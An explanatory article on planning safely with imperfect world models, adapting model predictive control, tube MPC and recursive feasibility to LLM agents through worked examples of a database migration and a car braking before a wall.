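# Safe planning for AI agents that act on imperfect world models

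## What does it take to plan safely with a model that is wrong?

Safe planning under model error means choosing actions that keep a system within set limits even though the planner's predictions are partly wrong. Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because a chemical reactor or a car never behaves exactly as its equations predict. Their main tool is model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Some versions are mathematically proven to keep the system within its limits, provided the model's errors stay within a known bound. The same problem now arises for LLM agents, which are large language models that repeatedly choose an action, such as a command or a web request, and read the result before choosing the next. These agents delete files, spend money and change the settings of running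 software, and their choices also depend on predictions of what each action will do.

### The world, the model and the gap between them

Suppose a company asks an LLM agent to move its customer database to a new server. The job takes twenty steps, such as renting storage, copying a batch of records, or running a check, and each step costs money. The company lets the agent spend at most $500 and requires that at least one verified copy of the database exist at all times, meaning a copy that a check has found complete and readable.

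The *state*, written x, is everything about the world that matters for what happens next. Here it includes the money spent so far, the copies that exist and their condition, and whatever else is running on the two servers. An *action*, u, is what the agent does in one step. A *world model* is whatever the planner uses to predict the next state from the current state and an action, whether equations, a program or a language model. (Usage elsewhere is looser. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus among AI researchers on what a world model is or what it should predict.)

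A *constraint* is a condition that must hold at every step. The state x must stay in a set X of permitted states, and the action u in a set U of permitted actions. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) point out in *Model Predictive Control*, a standard textbook, that limits on actions are often physical, whereas limits on states usually express what the designer wants. The equipment enforces a physical limit even if the controller does not. A valve, for example, cannot open further than fully open. Disturbances, however, may push the system past a limit on states. The company could turn its budget into something like a physical limit by giving the agent a prepaid card, though the card might run out halfway through the move, and the company has no comparable device to protect the last copy of the database.

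Control theorists write the next state as x⁺ and, in the simplest case, describe the true system as

x⁺ = f(x, u) + w, with w in W.

Here f(x, u) is the model's prediction, and w is the *disturbance*, the difference between the predicted and the actual next state. W is the *error bound*, a set that contains every disturbance that can occur. The equation holds for any model, because w is defined as whatever makes it true. The only assumption is that w is in W, which means that somebody knows, or is willing to assume, how wrong the model can be. For money, w is a number of dollars and W is a range of dollars. For files and accounts, subtraction has no obvious meaning, so w is best read as whatever the model got wrong about the next state.

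Errors reach w by several routes, and Rawlings and colleagues separate four of them. Each has a counterpart in the migration:

- An outside influence may act on the system, as when the network fails during a transfer.
- The planner may not know the current state exactly. The agent reads a log that reports a finished copy, and the log is mistaken.
- The model may have the right form but the wrong numbers, for example a transfer price that is out of date.
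- The model may leave out part of what goes on, such as a nightly job that empties temporary folders.

The textbook's general formula, x⁺ = f(x, u, w), lets the disturbance w interact with the state x and the action u in any way. The version that adds the disturbance as a separate term is a special case that makes the proofs much easier.

By the Shanghai team's definition, no model of the physical world can make w disappear, because a world model is a compressed account of physical processes that somebody must build with finite computing resources. In software, w usually remains too. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, but the agent rarely sees the whole input. Other users write to the same disks, the provider changes its prices, and a command's behaviour depends on a setting that nobody mentioned.

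So a plan can meet both of the company's limits according to the model and still break either one in practice. Overspending tends to build up gradually. Suppose the database is somewhat larger than the agent assumed. Every batch then costs a little more than predicted, and the errors add up rather than cancel because they have the same cause. No single bill looks alarming, but the total passes $500 near the end, when the records are split between two servers and stopping is expensive too.

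An agent can destroy the last complete copy of a set of records in one step. Suppose its model predicts that a transfer will leave a complete copy on the new server, so the plan then deletes the old copy to save storage. If the connection drops during the final batch but the transfer tool still reports success, the deletion leaves no complete copy, and no later action can recover the missing records. Even a check before the deletion doesn't help if the agent runs the whole plan without reading the result.

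### Predict, act once, plan again

MPC addresses that last mistake by never running through a whole plan. At every step the controller measures the current state x. It then searches for a sequence of N actions, u(0) to u(N−1), with the lowest total cost

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N)),

where x(0) is the measured state and the model supplies the later ones. The function ℓ gives the cost of each step, and V puts a price on the state in which the plan ends. The search admits only sequences whose actions lie in U and whose predicted states lie in X. Having found the best one, the controller carries out u(0), throws the rest away, measures the state again and repeats the search.

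A small example from Rawlings and colleagues illustrates the loop. The state is a single number, the model is x⁺ = x + u, each action must lie between −1 and 1, and the objective penalizes both distance from zero and effort. Starting from 10 and looking two steps ahead, the controller plans to subtract 1 twice, which would take the state to 9 and then to 8. It carries out only the first subtraction, then measures the state and plans again. The new plan starts from 9 if the model is exact, or from 9.4 if a disturbance has left the state there, and the controller doesn't have to identify what caused the difference. Without any disturbance, remeasuring would be pointless, because carrying out the first plan to its end would do just as well as a rule that reacts to each new state.

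Propoi proposed a form of model predictive control (MPC) in 1963, before the method had that name, and Lee and Markus described the procedure in a 1967 book on optimal control. According to Rawlings and colleagues, however, interest grew rapidly only when Richalet and his co-workers promoted it for industrial processes in 1978. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise dates the method's emergence to 1970s process control, particularly in chemical engineering. MPC suited chemical plants because they change slowly, which leaves a computer time to solve an optimization problem between actions. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), MPC has been standard in various industries since the 1980s, and one major vendor has reported more than 1,000 installations. Faster computers later made the method practical for faster machines. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles*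 (2026) describes more than two decades of work on self-driving vehicles, where the constraints include road edges and speed limits.

### The same loop in a language-model agent

Like a controller using model predictive control (MPC), an LLM agent works in a loop. It reads the latest output, chooses one action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a variant of MPC. At each step, a language model proposes several candidate actions. A world model, also a language model, predicts the text each would produce, and an evaluator assigns each prediction a cost C between 0 and 100 that reflects risk and progress on the task. Each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(−C/λ), with λ set to 10 in the main experiments. In a final call, the language model chooses an action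 given these weights, and the agent executes it before starting the next step.

The agent only partly resembles an engineer's controller, and the differences affect safety. An engineer's controller has equations for f and a formula for the cost. Lu and colleagues note that a language environment provides neither, so language models have to supply both. Risk also enters this agent's decisions only as part of a score. With λ at 10, a candidate whose cost is 10 points higher than its rival's still keeps about 37% of the rival's weight, and no rule excludes an action because its predicted result breaks a limit. An MPC optimizer, by contrast, rejects every sequence whose predicted states leave X, however low its cost. The agent's final call may also compose a new action that was not among the candidates, so the agent may execute an action whose outcome the world model never predicted.

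Most agents have less machinery than this. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey world models for LLM agents and describe many of the agents as largely reactive, choosing actions directly from observations with no explicit model of how the environment will respond. An explicit model takes the state and a candidate action and predicts the resulting web page, terminal output or reply as text. It may be a language model or a program written by one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a language model to make these predictions in seven domains. In one example, the model must predict the error message that will appear when a Python script runs out of memory, given only the script. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) puts the simulator inside the agent, so the model that chooses the action first produces a condensed forecast.

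An agent may depend on predictions even if it never states them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for recovering that model from the agent's choices. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent performs better or can reach more complex goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, though random choice makes the recovered model less accurate.

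These theorems offer limited reassurance because they assume a known bound on the agent's performance across many goals, which a company hiring an agent for one migration seldom has. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds that ordinary language-model training does not guarantee reliable predictions when the action is unfamiliar or the interaction is long. A one-off job on one company's servers could easily involve both unfamiliar actions and a long interaction.

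An explicit model makes it easier to find W, because one can store each prediction, compare it with what happened and collect the errors. When the prediction stays implicit in the language model, there is nothing to compare unless someone first makes the agent write its forecast down. Even then, the written forecast may not match whatever drove the choice.

### Three kinds of promise

The strongest form of the claim that an agent will respect its limits is a worst-case promise that the state will stay in X at every step, for every sequence of disturbances in W. Rawlings and colleagues explain that a designer can often achieve this when the disturbances are bounded, but never when they are unbounded, because some disturbance will always be large enough to push the system over any limit. They also warn that such controllers may fail if a real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, and advise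 keeping fault detection and recovery procedures in place. The promise therefore depends on W including the disturbances that actually occur. Enlarging W covers more of them but can leave the controller with fewer acceptable plans, and a W that allowed for every conceivable mishap would leave none.

A probabilistic promise is weaker: the constraints will hold with a chosen probability, say 99%. It can allow for rare disturbances of any size. The 99% may apply to each step or to the whole job. If it applies to each step, and failures at different steps are independent, the chance that all twenty steps of the migration stay within the limits is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If it applies to the whole job, the company runs a one in a hundred risk of breaking a limit. That may be acceptable when the limit is a budget, but many companies would want a stronger promise for the only copy of their customer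 records.

Most research on LLM agents reports a third thing, good average performance in tests. Lu and colleagues tested their agent on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. With one of the three language models they tried, it solved 65.7% of the tasks at the first attempt, against 20.1% for a simpler agent that considers one action at a time. This large improvement is good evidence that looking ahead helps, but it gives no bound for the next task, and it measures completed tasks rather than broken limits. The paper also reports how often the agent succeeded at least once in five attempts, which was 84.3% for the same model. That measure makes sense in a simulation that starts afresh each time, but not in the migration, where an agent that erases the only copy at its first attempt cannot try again.

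Control theory builds the worst-case guarantee from three ideas. A *tube* is a sequence of sets around the planned path that contains the true state at every step, whatever disturbance in W occurs. *Constraint tightening* holds the plan to stricter limits than the real ones, so that the true state meets the real limits wherever it is in the tube. *Recursive feasibility* means that if the planner has a safe plan now, it will have one at every later step, including when the records are spread over two servers and most of the $500 is gone.

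## How does tube MPC keep a disturbed system within its limits?

Tube model predictive control (MPC) plans within tighter limits than the real ones, which leaves a margin for disturbances. A company with a $500 limit might similarly plan to spend $400 and keep the rest for surprises, but tube MPC uses the error bound W to calculate how large its margin must be.

A tube covers every sequence of disturbances that might occur, so the planner doesn't have to test each candidate plan against them one by one. The number of sequences grows too quickly for that. If each disturbance took just one of two extreme values, a twenty-step plan would face 2^20 sequences, or about a million. Rawlings and colleagues warn that the number of constraints in such a calculation can exceed a million in process control. With a tube, the designer can also do the most demanding computation before the system starts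 running, so planning takes about as much computing as it would without disturbances.

### Separating the error from the plan

The standard derivation starts from a linear system,

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with w in W.

The state x is now a list of numbers, such as a position and a velocity. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the action u. W is a bounded set that contains zero and every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

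The planner works with a *nominal state* z, which follows the same equation without the disturbance:

z⁺ = Az + Bv.

Here v is the nominal action, the one in the plan. The *error* is the gap between the true and the nominal state, e = x − z. At each step the controller measures x and applies

u = v + K(x − z),

where K is a fixed matrix called the feedback gain. If the state is exactly where the plan put it, the controller carries out the planned action. If not, the extra term pushes the state back toward the plan. Subtracting the equation for z from the equation for x gives

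e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w.

The nominal action v cancels out, so the error depends only on its own past and on the disturbances. The designer can therefore bound the error once, before planning, and use the same bound for every plan.

For the bound to be finite, K must make A + BK stable, which means that errors would die away if the disturbances stopped. Starting from zero, the error after i steps lies in the set

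S(i) = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ … ⊕ (A + BK)^(i−1)W,

where ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. The latest disturbance counts in full, the one before it has passed through the feedback once, and older ones have faded further. As i increases, the sets S(i) grow toward a limit S. This limit is an invariant set for the error: if e is in S and w is in W, the next error is in S too. Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002), in *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances*, prove that such a limit exists even when A and B vary within known ranges. It is the smallest set that contains every error the system can reach from zero.

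S is an infinite sum, so it is difficult to compute exactly, and Rawlings and colleagues call this impossible for many process-control applications. They therefore stop after N terms and enlarge the result by a factor of 1/(1 − α), where α measures how much of W is left after N steps of feedback. Their example system has two state variables, each limited to between −1 and 1, and disturbances of up to 0.1 in each. Three terms are enough to make α less than 1, but the enlarged set is then so big that it leaves no room for a plan, while using four terms leaves some room. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) instead covers the missing terms with a small ball. In its example, the tube was much smaller than the comparison tube and left substantially more room for the plan.

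### Tightening the constraints

Constraint tightening uses set subtraction. The set X ⊖ S contains every nominal state z for which z + e is in X whatever the error e in S. In one dimension, this just moves each limit inward by the largest possible error. The correction K(x − z) also uses up part of the permitted action, so the plan must satisfy

z in X ⊖ S and v in U ⊖ KS,

where KS is the set of all corrections that errors in S can call for.

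If the error e starts in S, as it does when the plan starts from the measured state and e is zero, it stays in S at every later step because S is invariant. The true state x = z + e therefore stays in the tube, the sequence of copies of S centred on the successive nominal states. Each copy lies inside X by the definition of set subtraction. The same reasoning applied to u = v + Ke keeps the action in U. The argument doesn't depend on which disturbances are likely, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them from W. It does assume that the planner always has a nominal plan to follow, which requires a further condition on where plans end.

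Three papers from the early 2000s developed the method. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, addressed a known problem in which constraints and disturbances together can leave a predictive controller with no admissible plan. They showed that suitably restricting the constraints makes the controller robust. Their planner sets z equal to the measured state x at every step. Langson, Chryssochoos and colleagues (2004), in *Robust model predictive control using tubes*, designed controllers that steer the state along a tube into a terminal set, whatever admissible disturbances occur.

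*Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) lets the optimizer choose the nominal state z along with the actions, as long as the measured state lies in the copy of S around z. When a disturbance pushes the state off course but not out of the tube, the planner can therefore keep a better nominal state instead of starting again from the disturbed one. The controller guides the state into the copy of S around the target and holds it there, but it cannot guarantee that the state reaches the target exactly, because the disturbances never stop.

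### A system with one state variable

Take the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and require |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1. With no input or disturbance, x moves 20% further from zero at each step. With K = −0.7, the error follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w, so each step halves the error and then adds at most 0.1. The largest possible errors are 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2. The invariant set S runs from −0.2 to 0.2, because an error of size 0.2 becomes at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The corrections never exceed 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The plan must therefore keep |z| ≤ 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and |v| ≤ 1 − 0.14 = 0.86.

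Suppose the operator wants the state as high as the limits allow. The plan holds z at 0.8, which takes a constant nominal action of −0.16. If every disturbance then pushes upward by the full 0.1, the true state goes from 0.8 to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975, and approaches 1 without passing it. The action moves from −0.16 toward −0.30, well inside its limit. The reserve is exactly as large as it needs to be, since the same disturbances would eventually push the state over the limit if the plan held z at 0.81.

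Without feedback, K is zero and the error follows e⁺ = 1.2e + w, so old errors grow. After i steps the error can be as large as 0.5(1.2^i − 1), which is 0.22 after two steps, 0.99 after six and 1.29 after seven. At step 7 the possible error alone exceeds the limit of 1, so X ⊖ S(7) is empty and the planner must reject every plan of seven steps or more, including the plan to stay at zero. Raković (2016), in the lecture *Robust Model Predictive Control*, compares such planning to a careless man crossing a street. A controller that replans at every step would correct its course, but these predictions omit those corrections. The planner therefore rejects plans that the controller could have carried out safely.

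### When the true disturbance exceeds the bound

Now suppose the true disturbances reach 0.25, but the controller is still designed for disturbances of up to 0.1. The feedback still halves each error, but the error can now approach 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. With the plan at 0.8, the state can approach 1.3. It can exceed the limit on the first step, because a single disturbance of 0.25 takes it from 0.8 to 1.05.

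The total action can also exceed its limit. Suppose the plan calls for its strongest permitted action, −0.86, when the error is close to 0.5. The correction adds −0.35, for a total of −1.21. If the equipment can deliver only −1, the feedback no longer halves the error, and the next error can reach about 0.71.

The proof gives no guarantee once w leaves W, not even of a weaker limit or a high probability of staying within the original limits. The controller keeps running the same equations. It could detect a disturbance larger than 0.1 by comparing each measured state with its prediction, but only after the disturbance had acted.

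A wrong bound doesn't always cause a visible failure. If the plan stays at zero, an error of 0.5 leaves the state well within its limits. An operator could run the system that way for months, see no violation and conclude that the bound of 0.1 was correct. The state could then violate its limits when somebody asked for a plan near them. If the designer had known about the larger disturbances, the same method would have given valid limits on the plan of |z| ≤ 0.5 and |v| ≤ 0.65.

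### A system with two state variables

*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) applies the method to a double integrator, a standard test system that behaves roughly like a cart on a track. Each push changes the velocity, which in turn changes the position. Disturbances of up to 0.5 affect both. The position can be at most 1.85 and the velocity at most 2, with no lower limit on either. The push must stay between −2.4 and 2.4.

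They replace the fixed gain K with a more flexible rule that spreads the response to each disturbance over several steps. An optimization done in advance chooses the rule that uses up as little of the permitted states and actions as possible. The solution they print implies that the tube takes 0.925 of the position limit, 1.0 of the velocity limit and about 0.88 of the limit on the push. Even with an optimized rule, the plan has to stay below half of the original limits on position and velocity, but the effect of each disturbance disappears completely after four steps.

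In their simulation, the cart starts at position 0.5 with a velocity of −8.5, far from the target, and plans 21 steps ahead. Random disturbances push it off the nominal path, but it stays in the tube, which moves toward the target and settles around it. One random run is weak evidence about the worst case, so the assurance comes from their theorem, which covers every disturbance sequence in W and every starting state from which the planner can find a first plan.

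### The cost of caution

The reserve grows in proportion to the assumed disturbance. For the one-variable system with K = −0.7, the limits on the plan shrink as follows:

| Largest assumed disturbance | Largest error | Limit on nominal state | Limit on nominal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |

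At 0.5 the only plan left is to stay at zero, and above 0.5 there is none. *Anytime Primal–Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC* (2026) computes from the current state how large the disturbances could become before no plan remains, so an operator can see how much margin is left at that moment.

Part of this restriction comes from the choice of K. A gain of −1.2 would cancel each error in a single step, and for disturbances of up to 0.5 it would let the plan range up to 0.5 instead of holding it at zero. Another part is unavoidable, because no controller can keep this system within its limits if disturbances can exceed 5/6, or about 0.83. Such disturbances can always drive the state to a point where the system's own drift and the next disturbance push it further out despite the strongest permitted action.

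In *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems*, Sieber, Didier and Zeilinger (2024) compute the largest set of starting states from which some controller could keep a system with two state variables safe, then measure what share of that set each tube method can use. They increase the disturbance in one series of tests and the error in one of the model's coefficients in another. The two methods that redesign the feedback and the tube while the system runs kept a larger share than the older methods, especially when the uncertainty was large. However, the quickest older method was faster than both, averaging about 6 milliseconds per calculation with a ten-step horizon, compared with about 100 for the paper's new method.

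Errors in the model's coefficients can tighten the plan's limits more than necessary, because their effect depends on the state. Suppose the true coefficient in the one-variable example lies anywhere between 1.15 and 1.25. The prediction is wrong by at most 0.05 times the size of x. The simplest treatment adds the worst case over all permitted states, 0.05, to W, raising it to 0.15. The limit on the plan drops from 0.8 to 0.7 everywhere, even though the wrong coefficient makes almost no difference near zero. A tube that adapts to the current plan avoids some of this unnecessary tightening.

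Sieber and colleagues also simulate a small vehicle that takes off and lands vertically, with 5% errors in two coefficients and wind gusts of up to 2 metres per second. They could not compute the usual flat-sided invariant set for these uncertainties, so their method uses a simpler disturbance set and reshapes it during operation to cover the real uncertainty. A typical calculation took about 720 milliseconds. Updating the tube only every tenth step cut this to 17 milliseconds but worsened the overall measure of flight performance by about 8%.

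### Tubes that change size

A tube of constant width is wider than necessary at the start of a plan, when few disturbances have acted. In the one-variable example, a plan that starts from the measured state needs a reserve of only 0.1 after one step and 0.15 after two. Rawlings and colleagues describe a version of tube MPC that tightens the constraints gradually along the plan, which lets it start from more states. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses such a tube for a two-wheeled balancing robot. The width of each cross-section is 0.815 times that of the previous one, plus a fixed amount for the new disturbance, so the tube widens until it levels off at about 5.4 times its initial width.

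Tube MPC is harder to apply to nonlinear systems. When the effect of an action depends on the state, the nominal terms no longer cancel, and the same disturbance can produce a small error in one state and a large one in another. Rawlings and colleagues replace the gain K with a second predictive controller that only steers the true state back toward the nominal path. They simulate a chemical reactor under 100 disturbance sequences. The reactor's path varied less than under standard MPC, but it reached its new operating point somewhat more slowly because the plan could not use the full range of coolant flow. To choose the tightened limits in general, they suggest testing many random disturbances, which makes it highly probable, but not certain, that the system will stay within its original limits.

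For autonomous racing, *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) makes the tube's size σ part of the prediction. Its rate of change is

−(β − L)σ + f_σ(x, u).

The constant β is the rate at which feedback pulls neighbouring paths together, and L limits how quickly the disturbance can change from one state to another. The last term is the uncertainty added at the current state and action. If β is greater than L, old errors fade. The planner subtracts a multiple of σ from each limit, so it can get more room within the limits by choosing a path or speed at which the model is more accurate.

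Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025), in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, optimize the plan, the feedback and the error bound together at every step. They approximate the nonlinear system by a linear one along the plan and bound the resulting error by μτ², where τ is the largest deviation from the plan and μ measures how sharply the true system curves. A narrow tube therefore has a much smaller approximation error, which helps keep it narrow. Their theorem covers every disturbance within the assumed bound, if the planner finds a solution at the start.

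Leeman and colleagues ran the complete method on a cart balancing a pole, a system with four state variables, but the general-purpose solver was extremely slow. Their main demonstration is a simulated rocket landing with 17 state variables. Each update took about 20 milliseconds, well under the 50 available, and the rocket stayed within its limits, while a controller that only penalized violations broke them. To reach that speed without a custom design, however, they set μ to zero and dropped the condition on where plans end. These changes relax some of the guarantees, as they acknowledge, so the full theorem doesn't cover the rocket landing.

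### The assumptions behind the proof

The basic proof for linear systems uses five assumptions:

1. The controller measures the true state at every step. Without x, it can't compute the correction K(x − z). Raković describes a variant that works from an estimate of the state, but it needs a bound on the estimation error as well, and the tube has to be wide enough for both.
2. The designer knows a bounded set W that contains every disturbance.
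3. States have a distance between them. More exactly, one can subtract one state from another and add the difference to a third, because the error, the tube and the tightened constraints all depend on those two operations.
4. Some feedback shrinks errors faster than the system enlarges them. This requires actions that can undo a deviation, and enough time to take them before the deviation does harm.
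5. The constraints have an interior, with enough room for S inside X and for the corrections KS inside U. A constraint that permits only one exact value leaves nothing to tighten, so any error at all would break it.

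## Why can the planner still find a safe plan at the next step?

The proofs for tube MPC assume that the planner has a valid plan at every step. Having a valid plan now doesn't guarantee one later, because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can steer into a state where every remaining option breaks a limit. Recursive feasibility is the property that rules this out, and designers usually obtain it by restricting where plans may end.

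### A car that can no longer stop

A car is 13 metres from a wall and moves towards it at 4 metres per step. In each step the distance falls by the current speed, and the controller then either keeps the speed or reduces it by 1. The distance must never fall below zero. The model is exact, so nothing in this example depends on chance.

If the car brakes at every step, it travels 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres before coming to rest, so at 13 metres it can still stop. In general, stopping from speed v takes v(v + 1)/2 metres.

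Suppose the controller plans two steps ahead and favours fast progress. If the car coasts for both steps, the predicted distances are 9 and 5, which the limit allows, so the controller coasts and the car reaches distance 9 at speed 4. Stopping from there takes 10 metres, so a collision is now unavoidable, but the planner still finds two-step plans that stay within the limit. Even if the car brakes at every step from now on, it goes to distance 5 at speed 3 and then to distance 2 at speed 2. The planner first runs out of plans there, three steps after the controller chose to coast, because the best it can do is reach distances of 0 and then −1, which means the car hits the wall at speed 1. *Recursive feasibility*, a page of course notes, has a similar example with a position and a velocity, where tight limits on the action leave the planner without a plan.

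A planner that looked five steps ahead would have rejected the first coasting step, because coasting once and then braking gives distances of 9, 5, 2, 0 and −1. But the horizon needed to detect the mistake grows with speed, and at 30 metres per step it could be 31 steps. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) adds that for most systems nobody knows how long the horizon must be, and that planning so far ahead may take too much computing time anyway.

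### Where a plan may end

A *terminal set*, X_f, is a set of permitted states in which every plan must end. It comes with a fallback rule, κ_f, which chooses permitted actions that keep the state in X_f. For the car, X_f can contain every state whose distance is at least v(v + 1)/2, and the fallback rule is to brake until the car stops. Each step of braking changes the distance from d to d − v and the speed from v to v − 1. If d was at least v(v + 1)/2, the new distance is at least v(v − 1)/2, which is the minimum for the new speed, so the car stays in X_f.

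From 13 metres at speed 4, the controller has four two-step plans:

| Plan | After one step | After two steps | Distance needed to stop | Ends in X_f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, coast | 9 m, speed 4 | 5 m, speed 4 | 10 m | No |
| Coast, brake | 9 m, speed 4 | 5 m, speed 3 | 6 m | No |
| Brake, coast | 9 m, speed 3 | 6 m, speed 3 | 6 m | Yes |
| Brake, brake | 9 m, speed 3 | 6 m, speed 2 | 3 m | Yes |

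Both valid plans start by braking, so the car must brake at once. The planner still looks only two steps ahead.

A smaller terminal set is easier to find but more restrictive. The obvious choice is to require every plan to end with the car standing still. A two-step planner would then have no valid plan from speed 4, and a four-step planner would have to plan to brake at every step. Lunardi and colleagues observe that such sets are often known for robots but make them move slowly, because the robot must be able to stop by the end of each plan. Larger sets allow better performance, but computing them exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear systems.

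### The proof

Suppose the planner has a valid plan u(0), …, u(N−1) from the current state x(0). The model predicts the states x(1), …, x(N), all of them permitted, and x(N) is in X_f. If the model is exact, the old plan supplies a new one:

1. The controller carries out u(0), and the new state is x(1), as predicted.
2. Drop u(0) from the plan. The remaining actions lead from x(1) to x(N) through states that the planner has already checked.
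3. Append the fallback action κ_f(x(N)), so that the plan has N actions again.
4. Check the added step. The fallback rule uses only permitted actions, and the state it leads to is in X_f, so it meets the constraints too.

The shifted plan is valid from x(1). The planner may find a better plan, but that plan must also end in X_f, so the same steps give a valid plan at every later step. Suppose the car's old plan was to brake and then coast. After the car brakes, the shifted plan is to coast and then brake. This takes the car from 9 metres at speed 3 to 6 metres at speed 3, and then to 3 metres at speed 2, from which it can just stop in time. The controller may never carry out the appended fallback action, because the planner can replace it at the next step.

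The planner doesn't have to find the best plan, which Rawlings and colleagues note is usually impossible to guarantee for nonlinear systems. In a version of MPC they describe, the optimizer starts from the shifted plan and improves it as far as it can in the time available. If it finds no improvement, the controller can carry out the shifted plan.

### When the next state is uncertain

The first step of the proof fails if the model is wrong. Suppose the road is wet, and a moving car may slide one extra metre in any step. From 9 metres at speed 3, the planner chooses to coast, and the model predicts that the car will reach 6 metres. If the car slides, it reaches 5 metres instead, still at speed 3, and needs 6 metres to stop. The old plan doesn't cover this state, even though it passed every check.

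Rawlings and colleagues restore recursive feasibility by planning with *policies*. A policy is a sequence of rules, one for each step, that choose the action after the controller observes the state. For the general model x⁺ = f(x, u, w), the planner searches for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, which is called min-max control. It accepts only policies that meet every constraint and bring the state into X_f for all disturbance sequences from W.

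To find the states from which such a policy exists, they work backward from X_0 = X_f. The set X_i contains each permitted state x that has a permitted action u for which

f(x, u, w) is in X_{i−1} for every w in W.

From a state in X_i, the controller can therefore reach X_f in i steps whatever the disturbances do. The theorem (3.9 in their textbook) also assumes that the fallback rule keeps the state in X_f for every w in W. It concludes that:

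- Each set contains the one before it, so X_f ⊆ X_1 ⊆ … ⊆ X_N.
- Every state in X_i has an action that keeps the next state in X_i for every w in W.
- If the state is in X_{N−1}, the optimal policy for N − 1 steps becomes a valid policy for N steps when the fallback rule is added at the end.

The sets grow because the fallback rule takes every state in X_f back into X_f, so X_1 contains all of X_f. Any action that leads into X_f therefore also leads into X_1, which means X_2 contains all of X_1. The same reasoning applies to the later sets.

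Recursive feasibility follows. From a state in X_N, the first action leads into X_{N−1} for every w in W. The remaining rules still apply there because they cover every state the disturbance could have produced, and the fallback rule supplies the missing last step. W is used to define the sets X_i and to state the condition on the fallback rule, so the guarantee also requires the real disturbance to be in W.

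The theorem also bounds the worst-case cost under further assumptions. In their first edition, Rawlings and colleagues assumed that the fallback rule reduces the remaining cost under every disturbance. They now call that unrealistic and assume a reduction only when there is no disturbance. They still require the fallback rule to keep the state in X_f under every disturbance, so a disturbance may raise the cost without making the system unsafe.

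Searching over all policies takes too much computation for most complex systems, and Rawlings and colleagues present this version mainly for the insight it gives. Tube MPC restricts the search to a nominal plan with a correction rule. The nominal state is calculated from its own equation, so it always follows that equation exactly, and the simple proof applies to it. Raković and Mayne therefore require the nominal plan to end in a set that is invariant for the nominal system within the tightened limits.

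For small linear systems, a designer can compute the sets X_i in advance. *Feasible Model Predictive Control with Bounded Disturbances* (Hovd, 2006) does this for a system with two state variables, each of which may start anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. To have a valid plan from all of these states, the planner needs a horizon of 68 steps without disturbances and 69 with small bounded disturbances. Hovd also proposes a controller that plans only one step ahead. It finds the smallest i for which the current state is in X_i and chooses an action that leads into X_{i−1} for every disturbance. This keeps the recursive feasibility of the long-horizon planner with far less computation, but the system may perform worse on the way to its target.

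### What the argument requires

The argument holds only if the planner starts with a valid plan, has a rule that keeps the system safe after each plan ends, and makes predictions that cover whatever happens next. The constraints must also stay as the planner assumed them. If the car is 6 metres from the wall at speed 3 and an obstacle appears 1 metre in front of the wall, the car cannot avoid it, however accurate the model of its brakes is. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, lists changing constraints, disturbances and errors in estimating the state among the cases that need further analysis.

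The proof never uses the matrices A and B, so the system doesn't have to be linear. The proof also doesn't need a distance between states. Tube MPC subtracts one state from another to calculate its margin, but here the planner only has to check whether a state belongs to a set. The states could therefore be descriptions such as "the old server holds a verified copy and the new one is half full".

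In the database migration, X_f could contain the states in which the old server holds a verified copy and enough of the $500 is left to cancel the new server. The fallback rule would be to cancel the new server and leave the old copy alone. Stopping work would not be a valid fallback, because the rent would continue and eventually exceed the budget. With this terminal set, the agent could never plan to spend its last dollars on copying records. It also could not plan to delete the old copy, so finishing the move would require a larger set that includes states with a verified copy on the new server. Restoring a saved state might be another fallback, if the restoration works.

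### A finite set of states

When the number of states is finite, the argument can be written as a short procedure. Let F(x, u) be the set of all states that might follow when the agent takes action u in state x. This set replaces both the model f and the error bound W. A state is safe if the constraints permit it and at least one action from it can lead only to safe states.

That definition refers to itself, but a computer can find the safe states by elimination. It starts with all permitted states and deletes each one in which every action could lead to a forbidden or already deleted state. It repeats this until a round deletes nothing, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many states. Every state that remains has an action whose possible outcomes all remain too. A controller that always chooses such an action never leaves the safe states, and it needs to look only one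 step ahead. The same check would work on actions proposed by another program.

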